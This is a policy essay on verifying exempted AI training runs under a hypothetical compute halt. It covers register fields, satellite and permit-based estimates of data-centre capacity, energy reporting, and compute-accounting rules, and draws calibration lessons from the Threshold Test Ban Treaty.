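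About a third of the expected summaries were therefore missing, and secret training is unlikely to explain most of the gaps. A missing run identifier would be strong evidence of an undeclared run only if almost all developers filled in the field. If a third of legitimate models lacked an identifier, a missing one would be at most three times as probable for an undeclared run as for a compliant one, which would raise a 5 per cent suspicion to about 14 per cent. If strict rules cut careless omissions to 2 per cent, the likelihood ratio could reach 50 and the suspicion 72 per cent.

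The rules should therefore define which runs a developer must name for each model. A sensible requirement is to name every exempted run that contributed to the model's parameters, including the run behind any older model it builds on. Each run's entry should also identify the earlier run, if any, whose parameters it started from. This would expose a developer that splits one large run across several exemptions, unless the developer lied about the link.

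A developer could also cheat by releasing a model from an undeclared run under the identifier of a legitimate one. To prevent this, the authority could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that is computed from the model's parameters but reveals nothing about them. Anyone who has the parameters can check the code. For a model available only over the internet, Aarne and Petrie suggest comparing its behaviour with that of a verified copy, which gives weaker evidence.

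The largest gap is unreleased models. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that developers could train such models in secret facilities or in data centres without the security processors. But they argue that selling a secretly trained model would reveal the training run, and that companies are less likely to spend huge sums on a model they cannot sell. States may therefore be satisfied with checking public models.

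This argument is weaker than it looks because a company can profit from a model that speeds up its own research without selling access to it, and a government may want a model for its army or intelligence service. A halt would also make secret models more valuable by holding back everyone else. The matching test therefore works best against developers who want customers and is almost useless against a state that wants a private advantage.

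Outsiders can also test in the other direction, by starting from a register entry and looking for the model. If Alder's exemption ended in April 2028 and no hospital has seen its model two years later, they can ask what happened to it. Many honest projects fail, so the model's absence is poor evidence of abuse. The absence becomes more useful as evidence if the developer must declare at the end of the training run whether it has released, kept or deleted the model, because an employee can contradict a false declaration.

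### What a rival learns from a name

Competitors will probably learn nothing new from New York's list. A company with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP already has customers, investors and press coverage. China has published the names of hundreds of organisations that made filings, but this is only modest evidence that publishing names is harmless, because the filings concern services meant for the public.

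An exemption is different because its entry would appear before the model does. On 1 March 2028 Alder's competitors would learn that a small company is building a model to read medical scans, and how much compute it has. They might hurry their own products or try to hire Alder's engineers. But they could not start a larger run, because the halt applies to them too, and an exemption of their own would also be public. Delaying publication until the run is over would protect Alder for 60 days, but outsiders would lose the chance to watch the site and question staff while the chips are working. For a named company, the benefit of letting outsiders verify the run seems to clearly outweigh the harm from what competitors learn.

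Publishing the names of individual investors is harder to justify. It shows competitors who finances a private company and can expose people to harassment, while outsiders mainly need to know about corporate parents and governments. An authority could list small private shareholders only in the confidential file and publicly name any company or state with a large stake or a right to the model.

The EU's exception for trade secrets is broad enough that a provider might try to use it to keep a model's name off the list. Under a halt, a front company would have the strongest motive to claim the same protection. If the authority withholds a name, it should still publish a numbered entry with the other fields filled in, so that outsiders know the run exists and can ask why the name is secret.

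## Facility location: what satellites and power records show about AI data centres

Outsiders can use a developer's name to find paper records and a facility's location to find the building, which anyone can photograph from orbit without the owner's consent. Researchers already do this for the largest sites. The Frontier Data Centers Hub, a public database run by the research group Epoch AI, covers 96 sites whose computers can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW). Cooling and other overheads raise that to 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

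The hub started in late 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts coverage at 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group with no official powers, has therefore located perhaps half of the world's AI computing capacity, so a location field in the register would add most for the other half.

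### From a photograph to a number of chips

The researchers learn of sites from news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images of it by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of cleared land there and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling units with fans on top, rows of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

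They then look for permits. In the United States, a site with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit. The application often gives the number and capacity of the generators, and sometimes includes blueprints and the owner's name. The generators' total capacity is often close to the site's peak power, though the largest sites increasingly install less.

The calculation runs from the cooling equipment to the chips:

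1. Count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts fan number, fan size and floor area into the heat that each unit can remove.
2. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a factor for heat that comes from lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power, meaning the electricity that goes to the computers alone.
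3. Multiply the IT power by 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for other companies, to get the power of the whole site.
4. Infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.
5. Divide the IT power by what one such chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, to get the number of chips.
6. Convert the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their 8-bit speeds. Any chip that is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, as the H100 is, gets the same count either way.

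At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Few sites can be checked this cleanly. Product specifications allow the true capacity to be double or half the model's figure. Where the researchers had a reference value, such as a known number of chips, the estimates fell between 77 and 118 per cent of it. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because they had tuned it on the same reference data. They separately found that 80 per cent of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a better guide.

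Larger errors come from misreading the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. The model does not work for the usual Amazon data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips.

### One site, building by building

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, consists of eight similar buildings. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates its growth as follows:

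| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

The first building holds about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, each counted as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents. Its 103 MW comes to about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including servers and network. The researchers had six estimates of a whole building's power, including cooling, drawn from company statements and their own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

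In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six buildings with 618 MW had been delivered, or exactly 103 MW per building. This is only limited confirmation of the satellite method, because the 103 MW figure had come from Crusoe, which built the campus. The images mainly contributed the dates, and those were sometimes wrong. Epoch AI had expected about 600 MW of total power at Abilene by 1 April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, but moved the date to late May after a post by Oracle implied that only two buildings were working. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked finished in March, but one hint that they weren't in use was that fewer cars were parked beside them.

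### What a published location adds

No complete public list of data centres exists, so an outsider who doubts a register entry may first have to find the building. Once the address is public, checking the site is cheap, and a local newspaper could afford to monitor it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new roofs but are too coarse to show cooling fans.

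Outsiders can then compare what the entry declares with what they see. The Federation's study examined a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not match the activity in the images. Heat can also show whether a site is running. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), by SynMax, a firm that sells such monitoring, describes a drone flight over a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, in March 2026. According to press reports, the site had been expected to open in late 2025, but its cooling units were still cold. Epoch AI judged that one building at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia was operating, partly from the coloured smears that turning fans leave in a satellite image.

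The hypothetical entry for Alder gives 1 March as the start of training, so it would be contradicted if the site's cooling units were still cold on 9 March. Excess capacity is harder to judge, because capacity estimates are normally off by a factor of up to 1.4. Outsiders should therefore ignore an apparent excess of only 30 per cent over the capacity implied by the entry.

Dated images also show that a site is expanding, but not which company will use the new buildings. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took an adjacent 900 MW site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Someone with only images would probably have attributed the new buildings to OpenAI. A register that named the users of each site would prevent this mistake.

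### How small a site outsiders can find

The power that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw depends on the chips. For real H100s, Scher and Thiergart give about 130 MW per 100,000, which makes 13 MW for Alder's site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describe sites with very different hardware, and dividing each site's IT power by its capacity gives these figures:

| Site and date | IT power per H100-equivalent | IT power for 10,000 |
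|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 4.4 MW |
| Abilene, November 2026 | 0.81 kW | 8.1 MW |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 1.19 kW | 12 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | 2.1 kW | 21 MW |

Cooling adds 20 to 50 per cent. Even Alder's site with Huawei chips would have less than 3 per cent of Abilene's IT power. The Federation of American Scientists studied only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may be inside ordinary buildings, and Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that they may miss many sites below 100 MW.

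Dedicated searches do better. Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit of about 10 MW on a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence for that limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than a public program can.

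However, the physical explanation supports a limit near 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have them. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If chips become as efficient as the Omaha projection implies, Alder's capacity will fall below 10 MW by 2028, and the program's record gives little reason to expect that the program would still find the building.

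Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. An outsider would also need the utility's cooperation to get the records. Scher and Thiergart note that a state might avoid the grid altogether, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

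A state could also hide a site under water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that powering and cooling 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed is feasible. Repairs are the main obstacle. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and technicians cannot reach into a sealed capsule to reseat a cable. The heat would probably not show at the surface except in calm, shallow water. Construction would be easier to notice, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues think a state is more likely to hide a site underground or in a disguised building on land.

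The location field is most valuable for the small sites that a developer declares, because outsiders can then look at one building instead of searching thousands. They need the address of a 10 MW site far more than that of a large one like Abilene.

### What the building does not reveal

AI developers use the same chips to train models and to answer users' requests, so a busy site could be doing either or both. Satellite images may not even show whether a site is used for AI. *Space.com*'s *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* includes a thermal image of heat escaping from a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where the largest mine draws about 700 MW. Epoch AI's researchers at first counted five ordinary data centres and a tent at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as AI facilities, then cut the site's projected capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents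 after an industry expert corrected them.

A run can also use several sites. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* predicts that the largest runs will mostly stay in single data centres for the next two years, because those centres are growing fast enough. It adds that spreading a run would let companies use spare power in different places. A company that wanted to hide a run could also split it to make each site harder to detect. Four sites with 2,500 H100-equivalents each would together match Alder's capacity, but each would draw only 3 or 4 MW. An entry should therefore list every site a run uses, and the rules should treat training at an unlisted site as a violation.

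The check is weakest at shared cloud facilities. Developers rent chips from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret contracts, and at Omaha the researchers can only speculate that Google DeepMind is the user. Suppose Alder rented 10,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene, 1 per cent of the campus. Photographs could not show whether Alder had kept to its ceiling. Overestimating the campus's capacity by a factor of 1.4 would be an error of about 400,000 H100-equivalents, forty times Alder's share. The whole campus, at 50 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, could also complete Alder's 10²⁵ FLOP in under three hours.

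For a shared site, the register also needs the number of chips assigned to the run and the operator's name. As a condition of the exemption, officials could require the run to use a separate building with its own electricity meter and cooling. This would restore most of the location field's value, but it would raise costs for small developers.

### Quarterly energy reports

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Sen. Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 25 March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment. Under such a moratorium, a photograph of new construction at an AI site would be strong evidence of a violation. A training halt would not forbid construction, so the same photograph would be much weaker evidence of a violation. The bill would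 also make public some of the figures that outsiders now have to estimate.

The bill would also make the Secretary of Energy publish a report on every AI data centre each quarter. It requires at least eleven items, which differ greatly in their use for checking a training run:

| Items | Use for checking a run |
|---|---|
| Energy use and infrastructure needs | High: can show that a site kept working after the end date |
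| Heat output and wastewater | Moderate: nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so these test the energy figure |
| Financial vehicles; agreements on land, utilities and government bodies | Moderate: may expose a front company or a government customer |
| Water use | Low: depends mostly on the type of cooling |
| Greenhouse gas emissions and air quality | Low: may reveal undeclared generators on the site |
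| Cooling chemicals, noise, wages, jobs, absence of subsidies | Almost none |

Alder's exemption ends on 29 April 2028, 29 days into the second quarter. At 13 MW, the site would use about 9 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in those 29 days. If it ran at full power until the end of June, it would use 28 GWh over the quarter. Alder's whole run would need about 9 GWh at 40 per cent utilisation, so 28 GWh would cover three such runs. Idle chips still draw some power, and Alder might be using them to serve hospitals after the training ends, but outsiders could still ask what the extra electricity was for and expect a precise answer.

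The reports would contain nothing about computation, including the number and type of chips, the users, and the division between training and other work. Without the chip type, energy is a poor measure of FLOP, since Huawei's chips at Horinger need about 2.6 times as much power as those at Abilene for the same capacity. A quarterly total for a shared site also would not separate one tenant's run from the rest.

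The bill's definition might miss small sites. It covers any facility used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define, and any facility above 20 MW with very dense racks or liquid cooling. Alder's 13 MW site would qualify only if officials considered its work large enough. But the Secretary could use subpoenas and inspections to check the figures, which outsiders cannot do. The only item worth borrowing for a register would be an energy figure for the months of the run, provided the entry also records the chip type and whether anyone else uses the site.

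### Whether secrecy about location protects anyone

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies promised to be open about how they assess risk, unless this would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information. Belfield (2025) builds on this promise in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggesting that before a large run a company could disclose the location of the computers, their owner, their main energy source and their total capacity, either publicly or to trusted bodies. Belfield acknowledges that naming the cluster could invite cyberattacks, but argues that the largest sites are easy to identify anyway, because a 1 GW cluster makes economic sense only for training a frontier model and satellites can often see its power supply. Where publication would still add to the risk, Belfield would give the full details only to trusted actors such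 as the home government.

The hub supports the claim that these sites are visible. Thousands of people build each campus, and the cooling equipment is plain to see. The claim that a gigawatt site must be training a frontier model is weaker, since the owner can divide the chips among many tasks. A rival may know the Abilene site well and still not know which model is training there this month. A register entry that links a run to a site and dates would give that information to a spy, who would want to steal the finished parameters.

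*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines the physical, supply-chain and energy security of American data centres. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, it warns that relatively cheap attacks could disable top AI data centres for months and that spies could steal the models inside. Harris and Harris told TIME that Stargate's sites were probably vulnerable too. Since these locations are already public, leaving them out of a register would protect nobody. Harris and Harris blacked out the sensitive passages in their published findings and randomised the length of each gap. A register can likewise publish a site's location but withhold details of its guards, cables and power feeds.

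It is harder to decide whether to publish the address of a small site. Alder's building may have a single guard, and almost no one would already know where it is. Publishing the address would help journalists check the entry, but it would also help a saboteur find the building. A halt would make small sites more attractive targets, because exempted runs would be among the largest still allowed.

Exact coordinates are the most useful to outsiders, who can order an image the same day and know which building on a campus to watch. For a site of hundreds of megawatts, coordinates reveal almost nothing more than the site's name does. Outsiders can also find the building from the site's name, operator and town by searching local permits, but this is slower and works better in countries that put permits online. A region alone is enough only for very large sites. The Madison County search worked because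 Amazon had cleared a huge area of land, while a province might contain hundreds of buildings that could house Alder's chips. If entries gave only a region, outsiders also couldn't notice that three runs were listed at the same site.

Every entry should name the site, with one exception for sites below about 10 MW whose operators can show a specific threat. Their entries could give the operator and the town during the run and the full address when it ends. This delay would limit later checks, because free archive images would show the construction of the building but not whether its fans were running in a given month. During the delay, the authority should still publish a permanent code for the site, so that anyone can count the exempted runs it has hosted.

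## Compute ceiling: lessons from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Outsiders who know where an exempted run takes place can estimate how much computing the site could do and compare that estimate with the compute ceiling. Scher and colleagues, whose draft bans most runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words. One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The number was clear, but the two governments argued for more than a decade about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it.

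### The limit and the data exchange

President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT), roughly ten times the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 before the Soviets could reply, because the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Experts thought stations abroad could easily monitor any of the three levels, so the choice probably had more to do with protecting the American weapons programme than with verification.

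The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. Before then, the United States tested prototype warheads at two to seven times the limit, and American officials assumed the Soviets were doing much the same. A training halt with a distant start date would encourage a similar rush.

Each side relied mainly on seismometers outside the other's territory. A protocol, printed in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), required the two governments to exchange data that would help them interpret the readings:

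- the boundaries of each test site and of each geologically distinct testing area inside it
- the geology of each area, including the density, porosity and water content of the rock
- the coordinates of each test, once it had taken place
- the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two calibration tests in each area.

A calibration test is an explosion of known yield that shows how strong a signal that yield produces at that location. The protocol called for calibration yields as close as possible to 150 kilotons and never below 15. It also confined all weapon tests to the declared areas. But it gave neither side a way to confirm the yields the other declared, and it did not require either government to publish anything.

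A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to peaceful explosions, such as those for digging canals, because a peaceful nuclear device uses essentially the same technology as a weapon. The treaty allowed groups of simultaneous explosions with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons. Distant seismometers register only the combined yield, so if it exceeded 150 kilotons, foreign observers had the right to measure each explosion on site.

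### The same explosion in Nevada and Kazakhstan

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield in two steps. They first measure its magnitude from P waves, the earliest seismic waves to arrive. For each recording, they divide the wave's largest amplitude by its period, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance, then average the results from many stations. They then convert magnitude into yield, using a formula fitted to past explosions of known yield. American seismologists had fitted theirs to US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

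The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs far less, so the same explosion produces a larger signal there. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, with the yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10:

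- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield)
- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield)

Suppose the Soviet Union explodes exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, and an American analyst applies the Nevada formula to the signal:

1. The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or 6.08.
2. The analyst subtracts 3.92 from 6.08 and divides by 0.81, which gives 2.67.
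3. The estimated yield is 10 to the power 2.67, or about 470 kilotons.

A legal test can therefore look like one at more than three times the limit. By the same arithmetic, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation. The example is only a rough guide to what American analysts saw, because the US government's own formula is classified and the Semipalatinsk formula comes from work published in 1992. But the same effect appeared in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

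Calibration leaves some error. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives another formula for part of the Semipalatinsk site, magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log(yield), which converts a magnitude of 6.08 into about 107 kilotons instead of 150. The two studies may have calculated magnitudes differently, so their formulas may not be strictly comparable, but their results differ by much less than the error from using the Nevada formula.

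### Accusations of Soviet violations

The US Air Force's monitoring network began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for Soviet sites. But to avoid underestimating any Soviet test, it recommended only about half the correction that the data supported. In the example above, a legal 150-kiloton test would still be estimated at about 265 kilotons with half the correction.

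From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the treaty. In 1988 the director of the arms control agency treated a wide margin of error as evidence of violations, telling Congress that the government called them likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

A seismic reading above the 150-kiloton limit was weak evidence of a violation. US officials described seismic estimates as accurate within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of the readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. With a correct formula, a legal test at exactly 150 kilotons would read above the limit half the time, and a 300-kiloton test would do so about 39 times in 40. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2, which would raise a 5 per cent suspicion of a violation to 9 per cent. With the uncorrected Nevada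 formula, almost every legal test near the limit would read above it, so such a reading would be almost worthless as evidence.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Neither was neutral, since Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had sued for the release of Soviet test data. However, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that the Soviet readings were within the range that legal tests would produce. In 1990 the government weakened its own charge, saying only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

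The calibration data might have settled much of this earlier, but the two sides had agreed to exchange them only on ratification. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields accurately. Without ratification, the United States did not receive the data that would have improved its measurements. The exchange took place in June 1988, 12 years after the limit took effect.

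### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1987, weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva to help the diplomats resolve the dispute, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. This led to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country exploded one nuclear device at its own test site and both sides measured the yield there. The Nevada test was on 17 August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September.

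The Reagan administration wanted the Soviets to accept CORRTEX, a method of measuring the yield of a nuclear test. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. They calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. After the second test, the White House called the method effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

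The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, showed 140. The State Department insisted that the test had complied with the treaty, and it probably had, since CORRTEX was accurate only to within about 30 per cent. The result was awkward for American officials, who were asking for the same allowance for error that they had refused to make for Soviet tests.

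The public still could not check the Soviet tests. The Soviet Union had given the US government the yields of its own joint test and five earlier ones, but the government refused to release them. Paine's colleagues said the Soviets had agreed to publication. Their lawsuit failed after the Soviet Union dissolved.

In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Seismologists had recordings from Norway of four of the more recent ones, and the strength of all four signals matched the published yields to within 30 per cent. The study that produced the alternative formula also used the Soviet figures, but they changed its result very little, because it already had a similar relationship based on explosions of announced yield elsewhere. Scientists can therefore sometimes calibrate a site without its owner's help, but they still need known yields from somewhere.

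The Senate approved the treaty on 25 September 1990, after negotiators agreed on stricter verification. It entered into force on 11 December, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with bringing about ratification, though the end of the Cold War must have helped.

### Calibration data for a training run

Outsiders also estimate the size of a training run in two steps. They observe something, such as a site's electricity use, and convert it into FLOP. The conversion depends on the equipment, just as the conversion from magnitude to yield depends on the rock.

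Suppose Alder's computers used 10 gigawatt-hours during its run. At 40 per cent utilisation, and with the power figures given earlier for three data centres, the same electricity would correspond to very different runs:

| Chips like those at | Power per H100-equivalent | FLOP from 10 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Abilene, November 2026 | 0.81 kW | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
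| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | 2.1 kW | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |

Alder would be under its ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP with the Huawei chips and over it with either of the others. The highest estimate is almost five times the lowest, a larger gap than between the Nevada and Semipalatinsk readings.

The internal check needs no electricity records, but without information about utilisation or number format it gives only a physical maximum. For Alder's site, that is 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. The check cannot show whether Alder kept to the ceiling when the maximum is ten times as high.

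An entry therefore needs four pieces of calibration data:

- **Chip type** gives the peak speed and the power each chip draws. It leaks little, because rivals can often infer it.
- **Number of chips** matters most at shared sites. Publishing it shows rivals how much hardware the developer can afford, but they can often estimate that from the building.
- **Utilisation** is the most sensitive of the four, because it shows how good the developer's engineers are at keeping thousands of chips busy.
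- **Number format** is the number of bits used to store each number in the calculation. The number of bits alone reveals little about the developer's methods.

Under the nuclear treaty, the two governments had to declare the yields of only two calibration tests in each area, not of every test. An authority could handle utilisation similarly by running a standard training program on the site's chips before an exempted run begins, counting the operations and reading the electricity meter. The result would appear in the register once for each site and chip type. Outsiders would then know what the equipment can do, and the developer would not have to reveal how well its own software performs. Estimates would be less certain than if the entry gave Alder's real utilisation, because Alder might do better or worse than the standard program.

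The treaty's rule about the size of calibration tests is also worth copying. Calibration should use most of the chips assigned to the run. Chips usually spend more time waiting for one another as their number grows, so a trial on 100 chips would be a poor guide to a run on 10,000. Inspectors should take the measurements themselves, since the original nuclear protocol left each side to trust the other's figures.

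At a shared site, electricity and cooling readings give only the total for all tenants, just as distant seismometers give only the total yield of a group explosion. This is another reason to meter an exempted run separately.

Calibration data should be published before the run starts. If outsiders get the data only after a dispute has begun, as happened in 1988, each side will already have committed to a position. The data should be public because if only one government holds them, it can make or dismiss accusations that no one else can check.

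### What counts towards the ceiling

Calibration is useless if the developer and outsiders count different things. Scher and colleagues count either the operations in the number format actually used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The draft measures chip capacity in proportion to the number of bits, and on that scale one 32-bit operation would equal two 16-bit ones. On that reading, 10²⁵ operations in 8-bit arithmetic count in full, although they amount to only 5 × 10²⁴ in 16-bit terms. The same number of 32-bit operations counts as 2 × 10²⁵, so a developer cannot lower its total by choosing a different format.

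However, the rule is ambiguous for runs that mix formats. Suppose Alder performs 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 8-bit and 3 × 10²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. If officials apply the rule to the run as a whole, they compare 8 × 10²⁴ operations with a 16-bit equivalent of 8.5 × 10²⁴, and Alder is under its ceiling. If they apply it to each operation separately, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, and Alder is over. An authority would have to choose one method, and the second is safer because it never counts an operation as less than one.

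The larger question is which work to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting everything a developer spends on making a model, with a few exceptions. Developers often train several versions and keep the best one, and they repeat work. They may also first train a stronger "teacher" model and use its outputs to help train the final one, a technique called distillation. A narrow rule leaves all of this out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, recommends excluding recomputation and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers hide much of their work from regulators.

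They cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but Casper and colleagues point out that the figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, which served as a teacher. An invented breakdown of Alder's project shows how much the rule can matter:

| Work | FLOP | Narrow count | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the final model | 6 × 10²⁴ | Included | Included |
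| Work the chips had to repeat | 1 × 10²⁴ | Left out | Included |
| Two versions trained and abandoned | 4 × 10²⁴ | Left out | Included |
| Training a teacher model | 3 × 10²⁴ | Left out | Included |
| **Total** | **1.4 × 10²⁵** | **6 × 10²⁴** | **1.4 × 10²⁵** |

Alder could truthfully report using 60 per cent of its ceiling under the narrow rule while exceeding the ceiling by 40 per cent under the full rule.

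A full count is also much easier to check from outside, because electricity meters and satellite images cannot separate the final version from the abandoned ones. If the rule counted only the final version, Alder could explain any amount of extra electricity by saying that it had trained many versions that failed. Alder would be admitting a violation if it said this under a full count.

The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and large searches for the best settings. But a teacher model would probably count as a separate run, and using a finished teacher to write training data would not count, because it changes no parameters. The terms of each exemption should therefore state that the ceiling covers the compute used to train teachers and to generate data with them.

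Casper and colleagues propose two main exceptions, which suit ordinary regulation better than a halt:

- **Free, openly available models and data.** Their origins are often hard to trace, and anyone can use them. To stop a developer from releasing a half-finished model and then excluding it, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything that the same developer released in, for example, the previous six months. Under a halt, the exception would let a developer start from an open model that is itself larger than the limit, which is another reason for the entry to name the model that the run started from.
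- **Work done only to reduce risks to society.** This includes removing images of child abuse from the data or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Counting such work could discourage it where a fixed legal threshold applies. But an authority sets the ceiling of an exempted run individually, so it can add an allowance for safety work and then count everything. That avoids arguments over whether a particular task also made the model more capable.

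Casper and colleagues also want developers to submit itemised reports that auditors can check, with reasons for every estimate and exclusion. These reports belong in the confidential file, because a list of abandoned versions would show rivals which ideas had failed. The public only needs to know the counting rule, which should be the same for every entry.

The nuclear treaties came with an understanding, known as the "whoops" clause, that allowed each side one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers could not predict a bomb's yield exactly. Exempted runs do not need such a clause, because their compute accumulates over weeks and a developer can watch the total and stop before it reaches the ceiling.

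### An exact ceiling, a band or "above the limit"

The register could publish the ceiling as an exact number or as a band such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, or it could state only that the run is above the limit. Suppose the true ceiling is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and outsiders with calibration data can estimate a run to within a factor of two, the accuracy US officials claimed for seismology.

| Published ceiling | Run size that outsiders could call a breach | What a rival learns |
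|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 × 10²⁴ | Above about 4 × 10²⁴, twice the ceiling | The largest run the developer may carry out |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Above about 2 × 10²⁵, ten times the ceiling | The rough scale |
| "Above the limit" | None | Nothing beyond the fact that an exemption exists |
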